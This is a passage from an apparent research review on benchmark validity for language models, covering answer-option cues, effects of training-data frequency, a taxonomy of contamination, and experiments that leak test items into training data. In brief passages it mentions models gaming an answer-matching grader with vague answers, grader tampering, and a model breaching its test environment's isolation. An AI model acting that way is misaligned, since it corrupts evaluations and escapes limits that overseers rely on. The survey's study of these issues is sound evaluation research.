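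In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) measured the problem on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. The options are often complete statements of law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as real law without seeing the question.

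Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer every exam item eight times with the question hidden and the options in random order, then deleted the items it got right at least five times. Guessing would produce that result only 2.7% of the time. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The exam had been public since 2024, but Ovcharov's checks found no evidence that memorization explained these scores.

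Some models can beat 25% on such a test without reading the options at all. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" on 92% of the remaining items and scored 29.2%, because A was the right answer on 29% of them. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated what each model's habit would earn by itself:

expected score = Σ qⱼpⱼ,

where qⱼ is the share of the model's answers that name position j and pⱼ is the share of items whose right answer is there. For Llama this gives 28.7%, leaving an excess of half a point. GPT-5.6 had an excess of 26.5 points. Of the eighteen models not involved in the filtering, four had an excess of 8 points or more, and the rest had at most 3.1.

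Haiku itself scored below chance because the filter kept items on which Haiku preferred a wrong option. The filtered exam may therefore penalise models that guess as Haiku does. Filtering with several models reduces the dependence on any one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, takes a majority vote of three models because results from single models were noisy. A stronger model released later could still find cues that all three missed.

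Rewriting the options did not work either. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance also reveals a pattern, since a model could score higher by avoiding the option that looks best. The problem did not arise in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams whose options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on LEXam without the question and 80.8% with it.

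### Free-form answers

Removing the answer options also removes their cues, but someone then has to grade free-text answers. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second language model decides whether the response means the same as a reference answer. They first tried it on MATH, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. On MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with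 each other.

Mean accuracy on 2,576 medical questions dropped from 82.3% to 50.9% when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options. Guessing explains part of the drop, since a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 63.2%. Poor grading is probably not a large factor, because an expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the grading model's verdicts. But the researchers did not filter the exam questions, and some may not make sense without their options.

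That problem is common. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, which removed more than half of their data and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. A question with several right answers needs a reference for each, or the matcher may reject a good response. Models could also exploit the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities. The researchers did not test this, but suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

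## How the frequency of text in training predicts accuracy

Even when no test item has leaked into their pretraining corpus, models tend to do better on items whose words, numbers or answers are common in that corpus. To measure this, researchers need a corpus they can search, such as the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English documents. They pick out the key terms of each test item, count how often those terms occur in the corpus, and compare accuracy between the items with the highest counts and those with the lowest.

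### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, applied this method to arithmetic. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by the numbers from 1 to 50. They averaged its accuracy for each first number and calculated a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

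With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy differed by 77.6 percentage points between common and rare numbers. On addition it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Sorting the items by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer widened the gaps to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

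Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well on 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. The 77.6-point gap between common and rare numbers is harder to interpret, because common numbers are often small or round. Multiplying 10 by 18 is easier than multiplying 87 by 18, regardless of how often each number appears in text. The researchers made no causal claim and acknowledged that other factors might be involved.

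GPT-J was equally accurate on common and rare numbers when converting decades to years, scoring 99.6% on both with eight worked examples. The conversion only requires adding a zero, so GPT-J may have learned a general rule, or the task may have been too easy to reveal an effect of frequency.

### Likely and unlikely answers

The frequency of the answer as a whole can also affect accuracy. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whether the message is a normal sentence or nonsense. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still do better when the message was likely text, because they learn by predicting the next word.

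Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

With a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second factor, how likely the message is as English, should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it gives the right message a first factor of 0.9 and a near miss 0.1, but the second factor is 20 times larger for the near miss. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model is more likely to output the near miss. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as writing "changed" instead of "chanted" in a message about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

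To test the prediction, the researchers took sentences from a news site as likely answers. They replaced some words with improbable ones and then shuffled the result to get unlikely answers, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The journal PNAS published an expanded version of *Embers of Autoregression* in October 2024. GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks was:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
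|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The probability of the input mattered much less. It had little or no effect on most tasks, but a large one when models had to give the birthday of a named public figure. A model can't infer a birthday from a name, so it can answer reliably only if the birthday was in its training data.

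McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of one task, decoding messages in which each letter is shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In a large web corpus, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. People use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints online. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and under 3% with any other. A shift of 1 may be easier for reasons besides frequency, but a shift of 13 is no simpler than one of 12. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, though its accuracy peaked at 13 too.

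The models may still have been capable of the rare tasks. The researchers used plain prompts and claimed only that some cases were harder than others. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy, but the differences remained. The researchers did not test people on the same items, and people also find familiar tasks and likely sentences easier.

In benchmarks that compare the probabilities of short answers, a model could also favour an option partly because its label is common in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that "a)" is the most common option label in the Pile, while "c)" occurs about 21 million times and "d)" about 11 million. It also reports that Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, completes frequent phrases more easily. The counts alone do not show how much label frequency changes a benchmark score.

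### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, had extra training to solve problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. On the cipher task, o1 scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. Both scores are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

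The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. On five pairs of tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% when using the first letters, whereas earlier models did much worse with second letters. However, scores this close to perfect could hide a remaining effect.

The researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded likely messages about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but decoded unlikely messages better with a shift of 13. Forming acronyms from second letters was also harder for o1 than forming them from first letters. Its accuracy was only slightly different, but it used far more tokens, the units of text in which it writes its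 reasoning, on the second-letter acronyms.

These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are not reliable for models of late 2026. Stronger reasoning models would probably score near 100% on the original tasks. So would models that can run code, because a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher. A useful retest would need longer messages and lists, and would count reasoning tokens as well as correct answers.

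### Distributional memorisation

Memorisation usually means that a model can reproduce a training text word for word. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, defined a looser kind, distributional memorisation, as the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to answers and the frequencies of related phrases in its pretraining corpus. They measured it in four steps:

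1. Find pairs of phrases with related meanings, one in a question and one in its answer.
2. Divide the number of corpus documents that contain both phrases by the number that contain the question phrase.
3. Record the probability the model gives to the answer phrase when it sees the question.
4. Compare the two sets of numbers by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if they rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

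For example, if 1,000 documents mention "capital of France" and 600 of those also mention "Paris", step 2 gives 0.6. A model shows distributional memorisation if it tends to give higher probabilities to answers with a higher fraction.

The researchers tested Pythia models of many sizes, all trained on the Pile, after checking that the Pile shared no runs of 8 or 14 words with the test data. The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, where it fell as models grew. Within MMLU, it was generally stronger for subjects that depend on knowledge than for those that need calculation or logic. It was not statistically significant on translation or on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

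Wang and colleagues concluded that factual recall relies more on memorisation, and reasoning and translation more on generalisation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K maths problems, so the researchers compared the wording of the models' solutions with that of the reference solutions instead of measuring accuracy. Because the models failed at nearly all the problems, the results provide little evidence about how successful models solve them.

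Frequency could predict performance even without significant distributional memorisation. In the larger models, translations improved as related phrase pairs became more common in the Pile. Wang and colleagues suggested that the models had learned translation skills from relevant text and transferred them between languages. More training text on a subject can therefore help a model generalise, so a rise in accuracy with frequency is not enough to distinguish generalisation from recall.

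### Separating frequency from difficulty

Material that appears often in training may be inherently easier, as small numbers are. The corpus may also contain clearer explanations of it, or give a model more practice with it. Each of these would produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy, but only some would count as shortcuts.

Changing the numbers while keeping the operation the same can rule out the first explanation. McCoy and colleagues asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common online. They also asked models to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special meaning. Given 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula, but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the rare one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly worse on the rare formula. Llama 3 showed no significant difference, and Gemini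 1.0 did poorly on both.

The two formulas are about equally complex, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The models may have memorized pairs of temperatures, or they may have performed a calculation more reliably because it was common in training. Either way, a test of only temperature conversions would overestimate how well these models apply such formulas in general.

A correct answer may also be weaker evidence of reasoning when a model has been trained on many similar problems. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to compare a model trained on three problems in the style of GSM8K with one trained on 10,000. They argue that the next problem may require multi-step reasoning from the first model, but only familiar pattern completion from the second. The thought experiment does not establish how many examples would make the difference.

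Changing the training data is a stronger test of cause. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and versions of the model saved during training. The researchers found facts, such as the capital of a country, that the model first answered correctly at a certain point in training. They then went back to an earlier saved version, replaced the documents in the next stretch of training data that mentioned both parts of the fact (the country and its capital, for example), and trained the model on that stretch again.

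Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Replacing every document that mentioned either part of a fact completely stopped the model from learning it, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. In the opposite experiment, the researchers moved documents that mentioned both parts of a fact to an earlier stretch of training, and the model learned more of those facts early.

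A similar experiment on multiple-choice questions used a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a question. On MMLU questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned, replacing the top-ranked documents lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 46.8%. All these experiments covered short stretches early in pretraining, so they do not show how much the same documents would matter to a finished model.

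For factual questions, the relation between frequency and accuracy is partly causal. That does not make it a shortcut, since anyone learns facts about a subject by reading about it. A model would be using a shortcut if it answered "Paris" only because the word often appears near "France", without having learned that Paris is the capital. Nadkarni and colleagues found that only a fraction of the documents mentioning both parts of a fact contained enough information to answer the question, so their experiment cannot fully separate learning the fact from learning that the words appear together.

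Frequency in training data also correlates with how models store facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a linear formula matched the way OLMo models get from a subject to its answer. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the answer's. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that frequency affects more than the choice of a likely-sounding word.

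### Matching a whole corpus to a benchmark

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked whether word frequencies could predict the score on an entire benchmark. They trained models from scratch on four web corpora with the same training procedure, and compared each corpus with each benchmark by unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the corresponding share in the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the corpus contributes about 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and one that makes up one in 4,000 contributes about 12. The UCE is the average, so a lower value means a closer match.

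Corpora with a lower UCE produced higher scores on all ten benchmarks. A corpus's reputation for quality predicted scores less reliably. The newer corpora DCLM and FineWeb-Edu beat the older C4 on school science questions, but C4 matched HellaSwag more closely and produced better results on it.

Corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied how closely the training text matched the benchmarks within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much they lowered the UCE for seven benchmarks, kept different shares of the ranking, and trained models on the same amount of text from each. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in UCE. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, which suggests that the selected text suited the seven benchmarks better rather than being better text in general.

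Leaked items explained little of the gain. In one comparison, selecting documents this way raised accuracy by 4.13 points. When the researchers removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark item and repeated the selection and training, the gain was still 3.40 points. But documents with similar words also tend to cover similar subjects, so the gain may have come from relevant knowledge as well as familiar wording. UCE did not predict which corpus would give the best results in arithmetic or grammar. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the relation holds after post-training.

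## The ways test information reaches a model

Kim and colleagues' filter removed word-for-word copies of benchmark items, but information about the test answers can reach a model in other ways.

Many researchers define contamination narrowly. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the presence of evaluation data in a pretraining corpus. The paper compiles 566 reports on 91 datasets, and about three quarters of the reports found some contamination. For example, contributors reported that Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of mathematical text, contains items from GSM8K and MATH.

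A model can look up answers during a test, which a definition of contamination limited to training data does not cover. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a wider definition and divides contamination into five types by remedy, because someone who publishes a score needs to know which problems remain after the precautions already taken. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) had earlier classified leaked test sets by how their content changed before it entered the training data.

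### Five types of contamination

The classification depends on whether the information arrived during training or during the test. If it arrived during training, it also depends on what the information was about. Suppose a benchmark item describes a patient and asks which gene causes the illness:

| Type | How the model could get the answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data included the question and its answer. | Keep the items out of the training data. |
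| Derivative | The training data included the published case report on which someone based the question. | Check whether the sources are public, and write questions that require combining several. |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction from older evidence, but the training data included the later paper that identified the gene. | Ask about matters that were still unresolved at the training cutoff. |
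| Distributional | The question is new, but the model has seen thousands like it and learned that the most-studied gene is usually the answer. | Alter the items or generate new ones, and compare the scores. |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. | Isolate the test environment and review the logs. |

Each type can remain after the one above it has been fixed. Keeping the question private does not hide the case report, and checking the case report does not help if a later paper names the gene. A question about an unresolved case can still follow a familiar pattern. The answers to newly generated items can still be stored where the model can access them during the test.

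Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether holding the benchmark out of the training data would have prevented the exposure. If so, the contamination is direct, even if the model was trained only on a paraphrase. The test for temporal contamination is whether the outcome was already known at the training cutoff.

Distributional contamination has no sharp boundary, so one proposal is to test for it with altered questions. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that should not affect a capable solver, such as new names or numbers, and then reports the scores on both the original and altered versions. A larger difference than chance would produce is evidence of distributional contamination, but not proof.

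Contamination is acquired if the model gets the answer during the run, through any channel. Tampering with the grader is a separate problem, because it changes how the grader treats an answer without adding to what the model knows about it.

### What a private test set protects against

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, since they define direct contamination as exposure that holding out the benchmark would have prevented. But the claim also has substance, because case reports, later discoveries and familiar question formats are public even when the test is private.

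Keeping a benchmark's answers private closes the easiest route to acquired contamination, because a model cannot find an answer key online if nobody has put it there. The model may still find the source document, though, or the test environment may contain the answer. For example, a coding benchmark can include a project's version history with the correct fix in it.

Keeping a test private is also hard, because anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's website or interface sends the questions to the developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets through web interfaces. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, suspected that this happened with the financial dataset FOMC. Later GPT-3 models did notably well on it, although it came out after their training data ended. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models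 before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models, though they had no direct evidence of this.

### Exposure to the task

A model can also benefit from training on examples of a task that are not in the test. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination and distinguish it from test data contamination, in which the training data includes the test items and their labels. A model's score on film reviews is not zero-shot if its training data included thousands of labelled reviews, even if every review in the test is new.

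To look for this effect, the researchers tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. Models beat a baseline that always gives the most common label more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on newer ones. The researchers then looked at 51 pairs of a model and a newer dataset in which the model had not produced examples of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one pair.

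That result probably exaggerates the effect. A capable model can invent examples of a task it has never seen, so excluding models that produced examples may have excluded the best ones. Models without instruction tuning could not follow the request for examples, so they stayed in the comparison whether or not they had seen the task. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Another weakness of evidence from release dates is that it can depend on how the questions are made. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material can show very different patterns before and after a training cutoff.

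Angulo and colleagues list task contamination under the temporal type. By their own criteria, it fits better under the distributional type, because practice examples give a model information about a population of items, not about a later outcome.

"Training on the test task", a term used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, is broader still. It includes choosing a pretraining mixture because it raises benchmark scores, even if the developer adds no examples of the task. To measure the effect of task training alone, the researchers fine-tuned older models on task data and compared them with the original versions. The fine-tuned versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, gaps slightly larger than newer models' lead over older ones. When both versions then received the same further training, the gaps almost disappeared.

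### Three hard cases

If someone translates an English benchmark into Arabic and the translation enters the training data, the contamination is direct, because holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. Word matching would miss the translation, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that training on Arabic versions of benchmark questions raised four models' scores on the English MMLU.

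The reverse case is harder to classify. If a private Arabic benchmark is a translation of a public English one, keeping the Arabic version private does not hide the English original. By the same question, the contamination is derivative, even though the model has in substance seen the test item. Such cases may be common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs it examined rely on translated content, and that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset. For some languages, a leaked original could undermine the only evidence of a model's ability.

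A model may have trained on the textbook from which someone wrote the test questions. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the claim. If the test is meant to show medical knowledge, reading the textbook is a legitimate way to acquire it, as it is for a student. But if the test is meant to show that the model can diagnose unfamiliar cases, the model may instead recall a case from the textbook, and the contamination is derivative. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) similarly counts dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. For example, testing a model on patients from its training set provides poor evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

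Li and Flanigan's two categories don't cover a textbook chapter that contains neither test items nor examples of the task. If a benchmark copied its items from a textbook's exercises, a model trained on the book has seen the test items, and holding out the benchmark would not have prevented that. In this case, Angulo and colleagues' definition of direct contamination, which covers the item in any form, conflicts with their question for borderline cases.

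A model may train on practice problems in the same format as the test. Li and Flanigan count this as task contamination, so they no longer consider the model's score zero-shot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept such practice but would give every model the same amount before comparing them. Angulo and colleagues would call it distributional contamination only if the model relies on the familiar pattern instead of the intended reasoning. The three positions are compatible because they concern different claims. For example, a model may be able to solve school mathematics problems even though its score doesn't show that it learned from a few examples or that its design is better than a rival's.

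### Remembered items as spurious correlations

Suppose a test asks for the speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours, and a model has memorised the wording together with the answer, 60. Within the test, the wording predicts the answer perfectly. If someone changes 3 hours to 4, the right answer becomes 45, but the memorised answer is still 60. The link between wording and answer is therefore a spurious correlation. It is unusually narrow because it applies to only one item, whereas the word "not" helps to predict the labels of new SNLI pairs from the same crowdworkers.

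*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, similarly defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled, processed or modelled the data. In one of its examples, a model uses antibiotics to predict sepsis. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so the model is relying on a consequence of the diagnosis.

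Distributional contamination resembles the cues in SNLI because the pattern holds across many items. Derivative and temporal contamination resemble those cues less. For example, if a gene causes a disease, that fact is also true outside the test, and a doctor would want the model to have learned it. The score is misleading only if the test is meant to measure whether the model can infer the gene from evidence.

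### Answers found during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents find test answers online. They gave three agents from the company Perplexity questions from several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of that exam's questions, the agents retrieved a copy from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those same questions fell by about 15%, so the drop can't be due to the affected questions being easier. A drop of that size on 3% of the questions would change the score on the whole exam by at most about half a point.

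Older medical exams leak more often, probably because many websites reproduce them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent retrieved explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions it attempted from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. Its accuracy was 19% before it retrieved an answer and 79% on the next turn, although the researchers counted turns without a prediction as wrong. Finding the question or its source passage without the answer did not reliably help.

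Leakage can be frequent and still have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The largest inflation that Wang and colleagues report is about 4%, on a set of 149 questions, for which the Hoeffding margin on a score is about 11 points.

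Restricting an agent to curated sources may only change which tests leak. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no detected leakage on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Those articles would have been available even if the PubMedQA questions had been kept private.

Search can also reveal outcomes in a forecasting test that asks a model to predict past events. Testers may limit the search to pages from before the event, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found such filters insufficient in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They recommend stronger safeguards or frozen, dated copies of the web. Angulo and colleagues would classify the leaked information as acquired because the model gets it during the test, even though it concerns a later outcome, as in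 temporal contamination.

They also include cases in which a model breaches the isolation of its test environment. Their evidence is a single incident from July 2026, which they say shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### Disclosure

Acquired contamination depends on the model, its tools and the particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose a form to accompany each published score, with four fields:

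- Scores for separate groups of items, such as common and rare diseases.
- The elicitation budget, which covers the software around the model, the number of attempts and the resources allowed.
- Whether the tester controlled each of the five types of contamination.
- Whether a published procedure lets others generate new items.

Testers can enter "unknown" for contamination on the form, because an outsider cannot search a closed model's training data. They can check for distributional and acquired contamination themselves by altering items and reading the logs of their own runs. The form records what testers report but does not verify it.

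Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents to see what developers and researchers already disclose. The documents were benchmark papers, third-party evaluations and system cards, which developers publish about their models. The coders were looking for typical practice. They assessed only the first capability score in each document, on eight variables corresponding to the form, so a document could contain better disclosure elsewhere.

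Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, 92% mentioned the elicitation budget, but only 13% reported it fully. Only 5% fully reported controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. None of the twelve system cards fully reported any of the eight variables.

The coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, the median across the eight variables was 0.21. When one coder later recoded five documents, their agreement with their earlier codes was 0.84.

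Some of the kappa values are low because the categories are rare. For derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 although the coders agreed on 79% of documents, because almost every code was "absent". The coders agreed on only 55% of documents for acquired contamination, and rarity does not explain that disagreement. Ten of the eighteen remaining disputes were about whether the category applied to the evaluation. The share of relevant documents that fully reported controls on acquired contamination could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how the disputed cases are settled. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules for when the category applies, but have not yet tested them.

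## From exposure to a higher score

Even a complete list of the leaked items would not tell readers how much the leak raised a score. A simple estimate treats the test as a mixture of clean and leaked items:

score = (1 − c)a + cm,

where c is the share of items that leaked, a is the model's accuracy on the clean items and m is its accuracy on the leaked ones. Suppose a fifth of the items leaked, and the model gets 60% of the clean items and 95% of the leaked ones right. Its score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 67%. If it would have got 60% of the leaked items right anyway, the inflation is c(m − a), or 7 points.

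But the leaked items may be easier or harder than the rest. If the model would have got 90% of them right without the leak, its clean score would be 66% and the inflation only 1 point. If it would have got only 20% right, its clean score would be 52% and the inflation 15 points. The observed numbers are the same in both cases. Dropping the leaked items and reporting 60% would be 6 points too low in the first case and 8 points too high in the second.

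The formula also assumes that leaked items have no effect on the clean ones. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) checked seven common benchmarks in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* and found that all contained near-duplicate questions or questions that gave away the answer to another. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in translation. The model Bloomz was fine-tuned on data that included FLORES, a translation test, and it also did moderately well on language pairs it had not seen, mainly because it had memorised the target-language sentences. In such cases the leak raises a as well as m, so c(m − a) underestimates the inflation.

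Finally, m is not a fixed number. To find out what it depends on, researchers have put test items into training data on purpose.

### Memorising an answer without using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia mixed with labelled sentences from SST-5, a test of sentiment with five possible labels. The mixture included 1,000 test sentences and left out another 1,000. They then fine-tuned the model on the task's training set and measured two things:

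- Memorisation is the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen test sentences when the model fills in a hidden label, before fine-tuning.
- Exploitation is the difference in accuracy between the same two groups after fine-tuning.

With 200 copies of each seen sentence, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation was under 1, so the model had stored some of the labels but gained almost nothing from them on the task.

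When Magar and Schwartz added more clean text from Wikipedia, exploitation shrank in BERT-base but grew to between 2 and 4 points in BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters.

Timing also mattered, as sentences that appeared in the first third of pretraining produced up to 17 points of exploitation, while those in the last third produced none. This was partly because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, usually falls during training. When the researchers kept it constant, late exposure had a larger effect.

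### Questions, answers and copies

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared the effects of leaking test items with and without their answers. They trained GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens, and added to the training data either the text of each test item or the text with its prompt and answer. On the reading test SQuAD, which scores answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference, one copy of the text raised the score from 9.1 to 9.8, and one copy with the answer raised it to 11.5. On a summarisation test, a similar measure of overlap rose from 24.8 to 26.8 with the text alone and to 28.8 with the reference summary.

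Results on the other two benchmarks are hard to interpret because the models were so weak. They all scored about 23% on MMLU, which is worse than random guessing. On the sentiment test SST-2, the best model scored 54.9%, but always answering "positive" would have scored 55.8%.

Jiang and colleagues also found that scores rose with the number of leaked copies up to about 10 and then declined. With 20 copies, some scores were lower than the clean model's. In a 774-million-parameter model trained on 19.8 billion tokens, leaking 60 copies raised the summarisation score by about 1 point and MMLU accuracy from 22.9% to 23.9%.

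Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, worked at a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing the roughly 10% of test examples that the training data already contained. They then inserted translation tests from 2023 with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each sentence pair. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matches a reference. For German to English, with the leak nine tenths of the way through training, the scores were:

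| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 33.6 |
| 1 | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| 100 | 32.1 | 47.6 |

Across all language pairs, the inflation reached about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Leaking only one side of each sentence pair had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The larger model scored 35.7 with 100 copies of the English sentences alone and 33.5 with the German sentences alone.

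Leaked translations are also good training examples, so Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on new sentences from 2024. With 100 copies, the larger model's English-to-Russian score rose by 12.2 BLEU points on the leaked test and by 3.7 on the new one. This suggests that part of the gain was a real improvement in translation, although BLEU points on different tests are not strictly comparable.

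A leak had no measurable effect on scores for languages absent from the rest of the training data. The larger model still scored below 2 when translating from Wolof, Yoruba or Acehnese, even with 100 copies of the test in its training data. A model seems to need some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from memorising sentences in it.

### Writing out a memorised solution

A model can answer a multiple-choice question from memory by recalling a letter or a short phrase, but it may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens to recite the solution to a mathematics problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination with these longer answers using MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed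 with up to 3,162 copies of the test set. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended and used to train Chinchilla. The copies replaced other text, so adding them did not change the total number of training tokens.

A program compared each final answer with the reference. A widely used version of this program accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so the researchers corrected it first.

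With 10 or fewer copies of the test set in the training text, the models solved hardly any problems. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. One hundred copies is heavy exposure, since the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens and 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

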